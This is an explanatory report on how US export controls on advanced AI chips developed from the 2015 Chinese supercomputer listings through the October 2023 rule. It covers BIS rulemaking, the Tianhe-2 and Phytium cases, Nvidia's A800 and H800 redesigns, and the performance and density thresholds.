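# Chinese AI advances and changes to US chip export rules, 2015 to 2026

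## How US export controls on AI chips work

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government license before sending advanced processors, or computers that contain them, to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that writes and enforces export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, began restricting sales to particular Chinese supercomputing organizations in 2015 and introduced the main chip controls on October 7, 2022. After 2022 it tightened the chip rules several times, most recently in November 2026, and partly loosened them in January 2026.

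Several of these changes came soon after evidence that a Chinese organization had built a strong system or had found a way around the last rule. Judging whether that evidence prompted the changes depends partly on knowing how BIS makes rules, what those rules can cover, and how much of its reasoning BIS publishes.

### Why the controls target chips

The US government's stated concern is that AI could strengthen China's military and security services. In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put more emphasis on frontier models, which are AI models whose general ability is near the best available at the time.

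One public commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS agreed that some do, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design need advanced chips. This is a stronger argument for controlling supercomputers than for controlling commercial AI chips. BIS justifies the controls on commercial chips by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of applying civilian technology to military ends, which BIS says makes it hard to tell which sales are purely civilian.

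Chips are a useful place to intervene because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over 13 years. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations, while ten thousand such chips could in principle finish in under twelve days.

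In practice the chips take longer because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Developers split the work across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results before the next step can start, so a slow link between chips leaves fast processors idle. Each chip also has to fetch the model's numbers from memory. If the memory can't deliver them quickly enough, the chip runs well below its peak speed, which is why manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Memory is often the tighter limit when a company is running a trained model for users.

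BIS has set limits on all of these quantities at some point. Its main measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The 2022 chip rule also had a threshold for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule, added a limit on memory bandwidth.

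Compute (the total processing power that goes into a model) also has other advantages for regulators. According to Ansari's summary of the literature, it is quantifiable; detectable, since large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity; and excludable, since a government can deny someone chips but not a published algorithm. McGuire (2025), who had worked on export control policy at the White House and the State Department, told a House subcommittee that controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are among the most powerful US tools in technological competition with China.

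The same paper by Ansari lists ways that chip controls can fail. The controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, detect diversion (the movement of a controlled item to a user or country that its license or declared destination did not allow), and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent computing power over a network or combining many weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. Most later revisions are attempts to address one of these gaps.

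### BIS, its statute and its list

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiration date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the previous statute, from 1979, last expired in 2001, and presidents kept export controls in force for 17 years by declaring a national emergency. ECRA gives the executive branch broad power to control exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

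BIS exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of controlled items called the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022, covers advanced AI chips. Entry 4A090 covers computers and components that contain those chips. BIS refused a request to exempt machines with only one such chip, saying exporters could then evade the chip control by building chips into larger products.

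Whether an item on the list needs a license depends on its destination, and BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS usually names Macau alongside it. In 2022 the license requirement for 3A090 chips applied to China; a year later BIS extended it to more countries. BIS also began to look at ownership, so a company in a third country can need a license because its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country.

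Other controls depend on the use or the user. Under an end-use control, an exporter needs a license when it has "knowledge" that an item will be used for a listed purpose, such as a supercomputer in China. For most such controls, the exporter's state of mind matters as much as the item. Much of the industry's compliance work is finding out who the customer is, though companies sometimes avoid finding out.

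### What happens to a license application

An exporter that needs a license must apply to BIS, which reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. An executive order requires BIS to decide within 90 days of registering the application or refer the matter to the president, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

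The practical effect of a license requirement depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies deny an application unless the applicant supplies enough justification and evidence to overcome the presumption. Agency officials told GAO that applicants can still try to do this, so the policy is not formally a ban. Under case-by-case review, the agencies weigh the details of each application without presuming an outcome. In the 2022 rule, for example, BIS said it would consider the technology level, customers and compliance plans of certain foreign-owned chip plants in China. BIS applies a presumption of approval for some destinations. It also creates license exceptions, which let exporters skip the license if they meet stated conditions.

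When BIS moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications per year, according to its paperwork estimate, because companies are more likely to apply when they think they have a chance. This is a small piece of evidence that the wording of a review policy matters. A presumption of denial works partly by discouraging companies from applying, so a count of rejected applications would understate its effect. The January 2026 change also shows that BIS can loosen a control considerably while keeping the chip on the list and still requiring a license.

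### How US rules reach goods made abroad

Companies such as Nvidia design their chips in the United States, but foundries abroad, chiefly in Taiwan, make them. The foreign direct product rule lets US controls reach chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, which a rule limited to shipments from the United States would miss. According to GAO, the rule covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain US-controlled technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, was itself the direct product of certain US technology or software.

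If a Taiwanese foundry makes an AI chip on a production line that includes such equipment, the chip counts as a direct product. The seller needs a license from BIS if the chip also meets the technical limits of 3A090 and is going to a destination the rule covers, even if neither the chip nor the seller has ever been in the United States. Advanced chipmaking is hard to do without American tools and design software, so the rule covers most of the world's advanced chips.

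BIS has built several versions of this rule. In 2020 it extended the rule to chips that any firm makes for the Chinese company Huawei using US technology, software or equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2022 it added one version for advanced computing chips and another for supercomputers, and it widened an existing version for 28 Chinese organizations. A foreign-made part can need a license even when none of the 28 is buying it, if it will go into equipment that one of them produces, purchases or orders. BIS later made the advanced computing version apply worldwide and kept that scope in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

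The controls have very broad legal reach, but they depend on a foundry knowing who it is really making a chip for. A customer can hide its identity by ordering through a company that the US has not listed.

### The instruments, from a letter to a final rule

BIS's fastest instrument is the is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a published rule. Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024), a law firm's summary, says the letter specifies the items or activities that now need a license and the review policy for applications. A recipient that goes ahead without a license violates the EAR. BIS also sends milder letters, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes by type. In some of these, BIS warns a company about a foreign customer and leaves the company to resolve the doubt or apply for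 a license.

An is-informed letter can cover goods that were uncontrolled the day before. BIS sent some to chip companies shortly before the October 2022 rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) quotes a lawyer named Fischer, who saw "more and more" of them being used to get ahead of formal rules. Fischer complained that the items do not appear on the control list and that the treatment is unequal. Outsiders usually learn of a letter only when a recipient discloses it, so the reasons for it are harder to study than those for a published rule.

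The Entity List names foreign organizations to which specified exports need a license, and the requirement applies to everyone who deals with them. A committee chaired by the Commerce Department adds organizations that it judges have acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS needs no technical threshold to list an organization, but a listing applies by name, and names are easy to change. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which could then resume partnerships with American firms.

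BIS uses guidance to tell all exporters how it interprets the existing rules. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes one example. BIS reminded companies that they need a license to sell advanced chips to a firm with a Chinese parent, even if the firm itself is in another country, a requirement that dated from November 2023. In principle, guidance adds no new duty, but it makes it much harder for an exporter to claim it didn't know the rules.

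BIS has mostly changed technical limits and the list of countries covered through interim final rules, which take effect before the agency considers public comments and which it can amend later. BIS released the first chip rule on October 7, 2022, and put parts of it into force the same day. It received 43 responsive comments and answered them in the October 2023 revision. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was also an interim final rule, and took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

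A final rule is the settled version of a rule, but BIS can issue one quickly. The January 2026 change was a final rule that took effect immediately, and BIS did not ask for comments beforehand.

BIS issues all of these documents but does not always write them. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it attributed the November 2026 rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

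### Why BIS can act without warning

Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is largely exempt from this process because federal law excludes functions under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), with two exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review.

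BIS can use a separate ECRA process for emerging technologies that includes notice and comment, but in 2022 it declined to do so for chipmaking equipment, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions. Companies disliked this, and BIS defended the practice most fully in its replies to their comments in the October 2023 rule.

Some commenters wanted BIS to consult industry first. BIS agreed that consultation reduces unintended consequences and said it had consulted its technical advisory committees, but that the security concerns required quick action. It had chosen an interim final rule because it expected some mistakes and wanted to be able to fix them. BIS also received a request for longer delays before rules take effect. It replied that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given buyers in China time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

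Another commenter accused BIS of abandoning a long-standing practice of proposing rules for comment before issuing them. BIS disputed that this had been its practice and suggested that the commenter was thinking of an earlier reform, which moved items from the State Department's control list to BIS's. Those items were already controlled, so nobody could exploit the delay. BIS said that before that reform it had issued the vast majority of its rules without proposing them first, and that ECRA now clearly allowed it to do so.

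Keeping planned controls secret can limit stockpiling, but it does not fully prevent it. BIS takes time to develop controls, and the Congressional Research Service points out that firms may learn from the process that a rule is coming.

This procedure makes it harder to trace how evidence affects the rules. BIS does not have to lay out its case in a proposed rule or open it to public argument before deciding. A company ordinarily cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to make BIS justify itself in court. Researchers must therefore rely on the explanation BIS chooses to print with the rule, statements by officials, leaks, and information that emerges in Congress.

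### Three tests of a link

Given so thin a record, it helps to put the same three questions to every claim that a Chinese advance led to a rule.

Whether a Chinese advance could have prompted an export rule often depends on when officials began drafting the rule, rather than when they published it. BIS officials told GAO that they began developing the October 2022 rule that spring, drawing on information the National Security Council had sent in January. A Chinese advance that became public in the summer of 2022 could therefore have changed the rule's details or timing, but hardly the decision to begin drafting it.

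If a rule or an official cites a Chinese AI advance, that is better evidence that the advance influenced the rule than timing alone, since it shows at least that the government knew of the advance and thought it worth mentioning. But officials can also cite an advance to justify a decision they have already made. The lack of a citation is weak evidence that the advance had no influence, because BIS draws on intelligence that it does not publish.

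The third test is whether there is reason to think the rule would have differed without the Chinese advance. This test matters most and is usually the hardest to apply. The best evidence is a provision that closely matches an event, such as a new limit that covers a product the old one missed, or testimony from people who took part in the decision. A rule may also have had other sufficient causes, such as a plan already under way, pressure from Congress or a trade negotiation. In that case, the Chinese advance could pass the first two tests and still have made no difference.

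## Supercomputers and the first chip rule, 2015 to 2022

BIS added four Chinese supercomputing organizations to the Entity List in February 2015, five in June 2019 and seven in April 2021, and cited these additions in its October 2022 rule. The organizations built or ran some of the world's fastest computers, or designed the chips inside them. The AI chip controls grew out of this effort to keep American processors out of Chinese weapons design.

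### Tianhe-2 and its Intel processors

Tianhe-2, a supercomputer developed by China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), had led the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest computers since June 2013. It ran on American chips. It had more than 3.1 million processing cores, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* called it the world's largest assembly of Intel's Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators, and reported that Intel had given a discount of nearly 70% on them. The plan for 2015 was to double the machine to a peak of 110 petaflops, again with Intel parts. (A petaflop is 10^15 calculations per second.)

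US officials blocked the upgrade before they put any of the organizations involved on the Entity List. In August 2014, the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to ship these chips for certain supercomputer projects with Inspur, a Chinese customer, according to Intel's statement to The Register (2015). Intel applied for the license, and the government denied it.

On February 18, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security added NUDT and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. In *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the agency wrote that NUDT had used US-origin processors and boards to build Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, Tianhe-1A, and that the government believed both machines were being used in "nuclear explosive activities". It published no evidence for that belief.

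BIS named the machines, which makes the link between a Chinese advance and a US control unusually direct. But Tianhe-2 had already led the ranking for more than a year when Commerce contacted Intel, so its speed alone had not prompted action. The planned upgrade is more likely to have been the trigger because it gave officials a pending sale to stop. New intelligence about nuclear work could also explain the timing, but BIS did not say when it had reached its view of that work.

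The listing's written terms were fairly mild. BIS chose to review license applications for the four Chinese organizations case by case, but it set a presumption of denial for the people and companies it listed the same day for supporting the Haqqani Network, a terrorist organization. By 2019, applications for NUDT also faced a presumption of denial.

Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015) predicted that losing the Xeon upgrade would stimulate the development of Chinese processors. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, at the national supercomputing center in Wuxi, took first place in the TOP500 with processors designed in China. The Tianjin center switched from Intel to the Chinese chip designer Phytium, according to Western analysts cited in the news report *Biden administration slaps export controls on Chinese firms*.

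The ban probably explains only part of China's progress in domestic processors. Processors take years to design, and TaihuLight arrived 16 months after the listing. The Tianjin center helped found Phytium in August 2014, the same month Intel received its notice. China was already developing its own processors, and the ban gave them customers who could no longer buy from Intel.

### Exascale plans and an unlisted alias

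By 2019 China was trying to build exascale computers, which perform at least 10^18 calculations per second, about nine times the peak planned for the upgraded Tianhe-2. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) identified three organizations as leading this work: NUDT, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. Sugon had publicly acknowledged that its machines had military users. The Wuxi institute belonged to a research institute of the General Staff of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

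BIS listed Sugon, the Wuxi institute, and three chip companies with ownership ties to Sugon. One of the three designed server chips in the x86 family, which Intel and AMD also make. BIS wrote that these companies posed "a significant risk" of becoming involved in activities contrary to US interests, but did not accuse them of having already done so.

BIS based the 2019 listing on exascale projects still under way and on what it knew about their likely users, so the listing was more preventive than the 2015 one. It was also stricter, with a presumption of denial for all five organizations.

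The same rule describes how NUDT evaded its listing. In 2015, BIS had explained that it could not give advance notice of a listing because the targets might speed up their purchases, set up aliases or change addresses. Even after it was listed, NUDT went on buying under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the Entity List. The alias disguised little, since "guofang keji" is Chinese for "national defense science and technology", but an exporter that checked only the English name and the listed address could still have missed it.

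BIS added the alias and the four addresses to NUDT's entry. The evidence clearly led to this small change in the rule, since BIS could not have added an alias it didn't know about. The cause of the listing of Sugon and the others is much less clear, because the published reasons describe a program and its military connections but no particular event in 2019.

### Phytium and the hypersonic missile report

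The third listing came one day after a newspaper investigation. On April 7, 2021, *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (Nakashima and Shih, 2021) reported that a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC) was using Phytium's chips to simulate the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound.

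Designing such a missile means analyzing hundreds to thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag. Testing them all physically would be too slow and expensive, and the aerospace researcher Iain Boyd told the reporters that the work "could take a decade" without supercomputers. CARDC's scientists had written in papers published in 2018 and 2019 that they ran their calculations on Phytium chips. The papers did not discuss hypersonic weapons, and for that part of the story the reporters relied on former US officials and outside analysts, many of whom were anonymous.

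The investigation traced the supply chain behind the chips. CARDC had been on the Entity List since 1999, but Phytium was not on it, so Phytium could use American design software from companies such as Cadence. It sent its designs to Alchip, a Taiwanese company that handled the last stage of design and dealt with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made the chips. Phytium had signed an agreement with Alchip that the chips were not for military use, and TSMC said it knew of no product it had made for the military use described. Mark Li, an analyst, said TSMC was in no position to cut Phytium off unless the US government sanctioned it.

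BIS listed Phytium on April 8, along with two other chip designers and the supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The best evidence that the article did not force this decision is in the article itself. Nakashima and Shih reported that the Trump administration had been about to list Phytium and a handful of other companies in late 2020 but ran out of time, and that the package was awaiting action at Commerce. The rule's docket number, 210406-0076, also appears to contain the date April 6, the day before the article was published. Former officials had spoken to the reporters, so the article may have come partly out of the effort to get Phytium listed.

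The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), gave little explanation. BIS wrote that the seven organizations had procured US-origin items and supported China's military, its "destabilizing military modernization efforts" or its weapons of mass destruction programs, but it cited no computer, missile or report. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was more specific, connecting supercomputing to nuclear and hypersonic weapons in a statement quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021).

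Officials also gave reporters details that were not in the official notice. According to *Biden administration slaps export controls on Chinese firms*, they said that all seven organizations were linked to China's exascale effort and that some supported a PLA codebreaking institute.

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing its power to protect a technological monopoly, and said that containment would only strengthen China's determination to innovate independently. In an updated version of the article, republished by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), American analysts welcomed the listing but warned that China would get around it unless the administration also restricted foreign foundries that used American tools.

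The analysts had identified a real gap, because a listing restricts only items subject to US export rules, and many chips made in Taiwan were not. Later that year, when the press reported a possible new test of a Chinese hypersonic glide vehicle, The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* described renewed debate in Washington over whether Chinese firms should be able to use TSMC at all.

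### What the 2022 rule took from the listings

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap that Phytium had exposed by widening the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organizations. These included all 16 from the three supercomputer listings, along with six AI and surveillance companies, three universities and three chip organizations. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on US technology are made outside the United States, so ordinary export controls would do little to stop them.

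Another provision fits the Phytium case more closely. BIS began requiring companies headquartered in China to get a license before exporting technology for making advanced chips from China, if they had developed it with certain software under US export controls. A Chinese designer does something like this when it sends a chip design to a foundry in Taiwan. To justify the requirement, BIS cited the "historical precedent" of Chinese-designed chips that ended up supporting the military. Elsewhere in the rule, it singled out Phytium from the seven organizations it had listed in 2021. The match between the provision and the Phytium case seems unlikely to be a coincidence, although BIS could have designed the provision without knowing about Phytium.

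The rule also restricted exports for any supercomputer in China, whoever owned it. An exporter now needed a license for many chips and computers if it knew they would go into such a machine, including chips far too slow to fall under the new entry for advanced AI chips. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. The blocked upgrade to Tianhe-2 would have slightly exceeded the speed threshold.

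An organization on the Entity List can change its name, as NUDT showed, but it can't easily hide that it is buying parts for a 100-petaflop computer. The control still depended on the exporter knowing what the parts were for. The new chip entry, 3A090, avoided this weakness by requiring a license for any sale to China of a chip above certain limits.

### Letters, a speech and a rule

BIS applied the chip control to two companies before it published the rule. In late August 2022 it sent letters to Nvidia and AMD, the two main American designers of AI chips, telling them they needed licenses to sell their most advanced products to China. Nvidia disclosed that its letter covered the A100, then its main chip for training AI models, and the forthcoming H100. The company said the government's stated concern was military use, and that about $400 million of sales to China that quarter were at risk.

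On September 16 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the broader policy in a speech. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for chips and some other fields, and that the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". BIS released the rule three weeks later, on October 7.

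Officials seeking the largest possible lead can restrict the best American chips without waiting for any Chinese advance, whereas officials trying to stay two generations ahead need to know what China can do before they decide what to restrict. The speech therefore suggests that the policy did not depend on a particular Chinese achievement.

The order of these events is also weak evidence of what caused them. BIS had been developing the rule since the spring, so most of the important choices were probably under way before the letters and the speech. But without the letters, Chinese buyers would have had two weeks to order A100s, because BIS put the equipment controls into force on October 7 and the chip controls on October 21.

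### Why the A100 was caught

Under the original version of 3A090, a chip needed a license for China if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips, not counting volatile memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding both directions together.
- Its total processing performance (speed times bit length) came to 4,800 or more.

BIS gave two examples of chips that would just reach the second limit, one performing 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and the other 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying speed by bit length puts both on the same scale, so a company could not avoid the limit by advertising its chip's speed in a different number format.

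Nvidia rated the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which was 4% over the limit. The A100's links to other chips carried 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the rule's minimum. The H100's processing score was more than three times the limit, and its links were faster.

Some AI chips can skip calculations that involve zeros, which roughly doubles their advertised speed. BIS counted only the speed without this skipping, but the A100 still exceeded the limit.

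BIS appears to have set the thresholds around the A100, though it didn't say so. The chip meets one threshold exactly and exceeds the other by 4%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The thresholds don't refer to what Chinese chips could do or how much computing Chinese models had used.

The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a company could avoid it by designing a chip that failed to meet just one, as Nvidia soon did with the A800 and H800. BIS also set no limit on how fast a chip could read its memory.

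BIS expected the rule to produce 1,700 license applications a year, about 1,600 from the chip entry and its related controls and five from the supercomputer control. Most of the evidence BIS had gathered since 2015 was about supercomputers, but by its estimate nearly all of the rule's everyday effect would be on trade in commercial chips.

### The evidence BIS gave

BIS opened the rule by stating that China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" and had announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. Besides the weapons design, military planning and surveillance described earlier, BIS objected to China's use of advanced computing in autonomous military systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. To support the controls on chipmaking, it quoted a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a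 decade.

BIS gave a similar reason for the controls on chipmaking, writing that China was developing and producing advanced chips for weapons. It did not identify a plant or product that showed how far Chinese manufacturing had come. The controls covered equipment and services for Chinese plants that made certain kinds of advanced memory or logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below (a smaller number indicates a more advanced process).

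BIS did not name any Chinese AI models in the rule. The only Chinese computers it named were Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, both at least nine years old by then. It named AI companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, only in the list of organizations that would face wider controls, and it did not discuss anything they had built.

BIS could have cited Chinese models. In April 2021 Huawei and its partners presented PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. This comparison overstates the difference between the two models, because Wu Dao 2.0 used only some of its parameters for any given input.

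GLM-130B, which researchers at Tsinghua University released in August 2022, would have been the Chinese model most relevant to the first chip rule, but it appeared too late to have prompted work on the rule. The researchers trained it on 768 A100s over about two months. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. With 130 billion parameters and about 400 billion tokens, that is roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about the same as GPT-3 needed two years earlier. The model showed that Chinese researchers could make good use of the A100, which BIS was about to control, but not that they had caught up with the best American developers.

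Officials may have followed Chinese models more closely than the rule indicates. Wu Dao and PanGu-α were public well before drafting began, and BIS did not mention exascale computing in its 2021 notice, which shows how much it can leave out. But the published reasons, the thresholds and Sullivan's speech all fit a policy that would have made sense without either model.

The rule therefore responded to a supercomputing capability that China already had, and BIS had tracked particular machines, buyers and suppliers in that field for years. In AI, the rule mostly anticipated future capabilities. The main exception was surveillance, for which BIS said China was already using AI. It had restricted several of the 28 companies on its list in 2019 and 2020. For language models, BIS restricted the chips before it had publicly identified any Chinese model as a concern.

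## Redesigned chips, overseas data centers and the October 2023 rule

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if it had a high processing speed and also exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, which kept the processing speed but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS changed the criteria so that both products needed a license. It also began to control sales to Chinese companies abroad, after reports that some were using controlled chips in data centers outside China.

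### The A800 and H800

Nvidia confirmed the A800 in November 2022, a month after the rule. The chip exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the A100's 600, according to a Chinese distributor's website cited in a Reuters story (Euronews, 2022). Its other main specifications were the same or nearly the same as the A100's, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The A800 therefore still slightly exceeded the 2022 processing limit but fell below the link speed threshold.

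Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the test's limits. The company said the chip had gone into production in the third quarter, so it must have planned the change before BIS published the rule or very soon after. It had advance warning from the letter it received in August 2022, which by Nvidia's account covered future chips that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and link speed.

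In early 2023 Nvidia made the same kind of change to the H100. The resulting H800 had about half the H100's link speed, according to a Reuters report cited by Data Center Dynamics. The H100's speed is 900 gigabytes per second, so half would be about 450, well under the 600 limit. Nvidia declined to give the exact differences but confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800.

The 2022 rule left a large gap. By slowing the links between chips in the H800, Nvidia could sell China nearly all of the H100's processing power, more than three times the rule's limit.

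BIS later disclosed that it received fewer license applications in the first year than the 1,700 it had predicted. The A800 and H800 probably explain part of the shortfall, since Chinese buyers had little reason to wait for a license that BIS would likely deny when they could order a close substitute. At least two Chinese server makers offered machines with the A800, and one had previously advertised the same product with the A100.

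### How much a slower link matters

Cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second makes each data transfer between chips take 1.5 times as long. A whole training run slows down by less because the chips spend much of their time calculating.

Suppose a run on A100s takes 100 days, with the chips calculating for 80 days and waiting for each other's data for 20. On A800s, the calculating still takes 80 days but the waiting grows to 30, so the run takes 110 days. If the links are half as fast, as on the H800, the waiting grows to 40 days and the run takes 120. This split is only an illustration, and it varies a lot with the model and the size of the cluster. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by sending one set of results while the chips work on the next, and a company with enough money can buy more chips.

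The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached a similar view in the October 2023 rule, writing that it had kept studying the controls after 2022 and had learned that certain uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It attributed the concerns behind the new rule to open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community. It did not say which of these had led to this finding, and it published no measurements.

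Anyone could compare the A800's published specifications with the rule, so BIS had little need for secret information. Much of the work of revising the limits seems to have been technical. BIS said it had "engaged extensively" with its technical advisory committees, and Fortune (2023) reported that the updates came from consulting industry and analyzing the technology.

On June 28, 2023, Bloomberg Law's *US Is Planning New AI Chip Export Controls Aimed at Nvidia* (2023) reported that a Commerce Department proposal aimed partly at the A800 was expected in July. Within about eight months of the chip's appearance, officials had therefore decided to act, but they took almost four more months to publish the rule.

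BIS dropped link speed from the definition of a controlled chip, but it asked for comments on exempting products with much stricter link limits than the A800's 400 gigabytes per second. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely within one product, but the product could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second externally. The chips would verify each other's identity with cryptographic signatures, so that a buyer couldn't simply wire more of them together. Such a product could train small or medium models, but connecting many of them would be of little use for training a very large one.

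### Total processing performance and performance density

The new test uses two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is nearly the same measure as the one in the 2022 rule, with a more careful definition. Commenters had complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for an "operation", so BIS specified the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models consist largely of such steps. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, and BIS adopted the same convention:

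TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

If a chip can work in several number formats, the one that gives the highest TPP counts.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. The area includes only logic silicon made with non-planar transistors, the kind that advanced factories use, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by attaching cheap silicon from an older process.

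BIS added density because it expected buyers to replace one large chip with several small ones. Cutting an A100 in half would halve its TPP to about 2,500, far below the old limit of 4,800, and two halves with a good link between them could do roughly the work of the original. Each half would still have the same density as the whole chip.

The rule divides controlled chips into two classes. Entry 3A090.a covers a chip with either:

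- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

Entry 3A090.b covers less powerful chips that BIS thought a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. A chip falls in this class if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

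BIS set a presumption of denial for exports to China of data center chips in 3A090.a. It created a license exception for data center chips in 3A090.b. The exporter notifies BIS, and the government has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a license. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year. It exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers unless their TPP reached 4,800. Exporters could also use the notification procedure for the ones that did, mainly a few powerful gaming chips.

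The results below use Nvidia's published speeds and silicon areas for the fastest versions of its chips for China, including the H20, which it designed after the October 2023 rule.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Density | Position under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
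| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both classes |

Officials told reporters that the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. It does, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't need it for that. Both chips have a TPP above 4,800, so removing the link-speed condition was enough to capture them. BIS more accurately described the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds" in its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

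BIS did not explain the density figure of 5.92, but it seems to have based it on the A100 again. A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 has that density if its silicon measures 811 square millimeters, slightly less than the A100's.

The density thresholds also made it much harder to build a chip just under the old limit. A chip with a TPP of 4,799 would need about 3,000 square millimeters of advanced silicon to stay out of both classes, more than three times the area of the A100. In practice, a company that wanted to sell a large data center chip to China without notifying BIS had to keep its TPP below 2,400.

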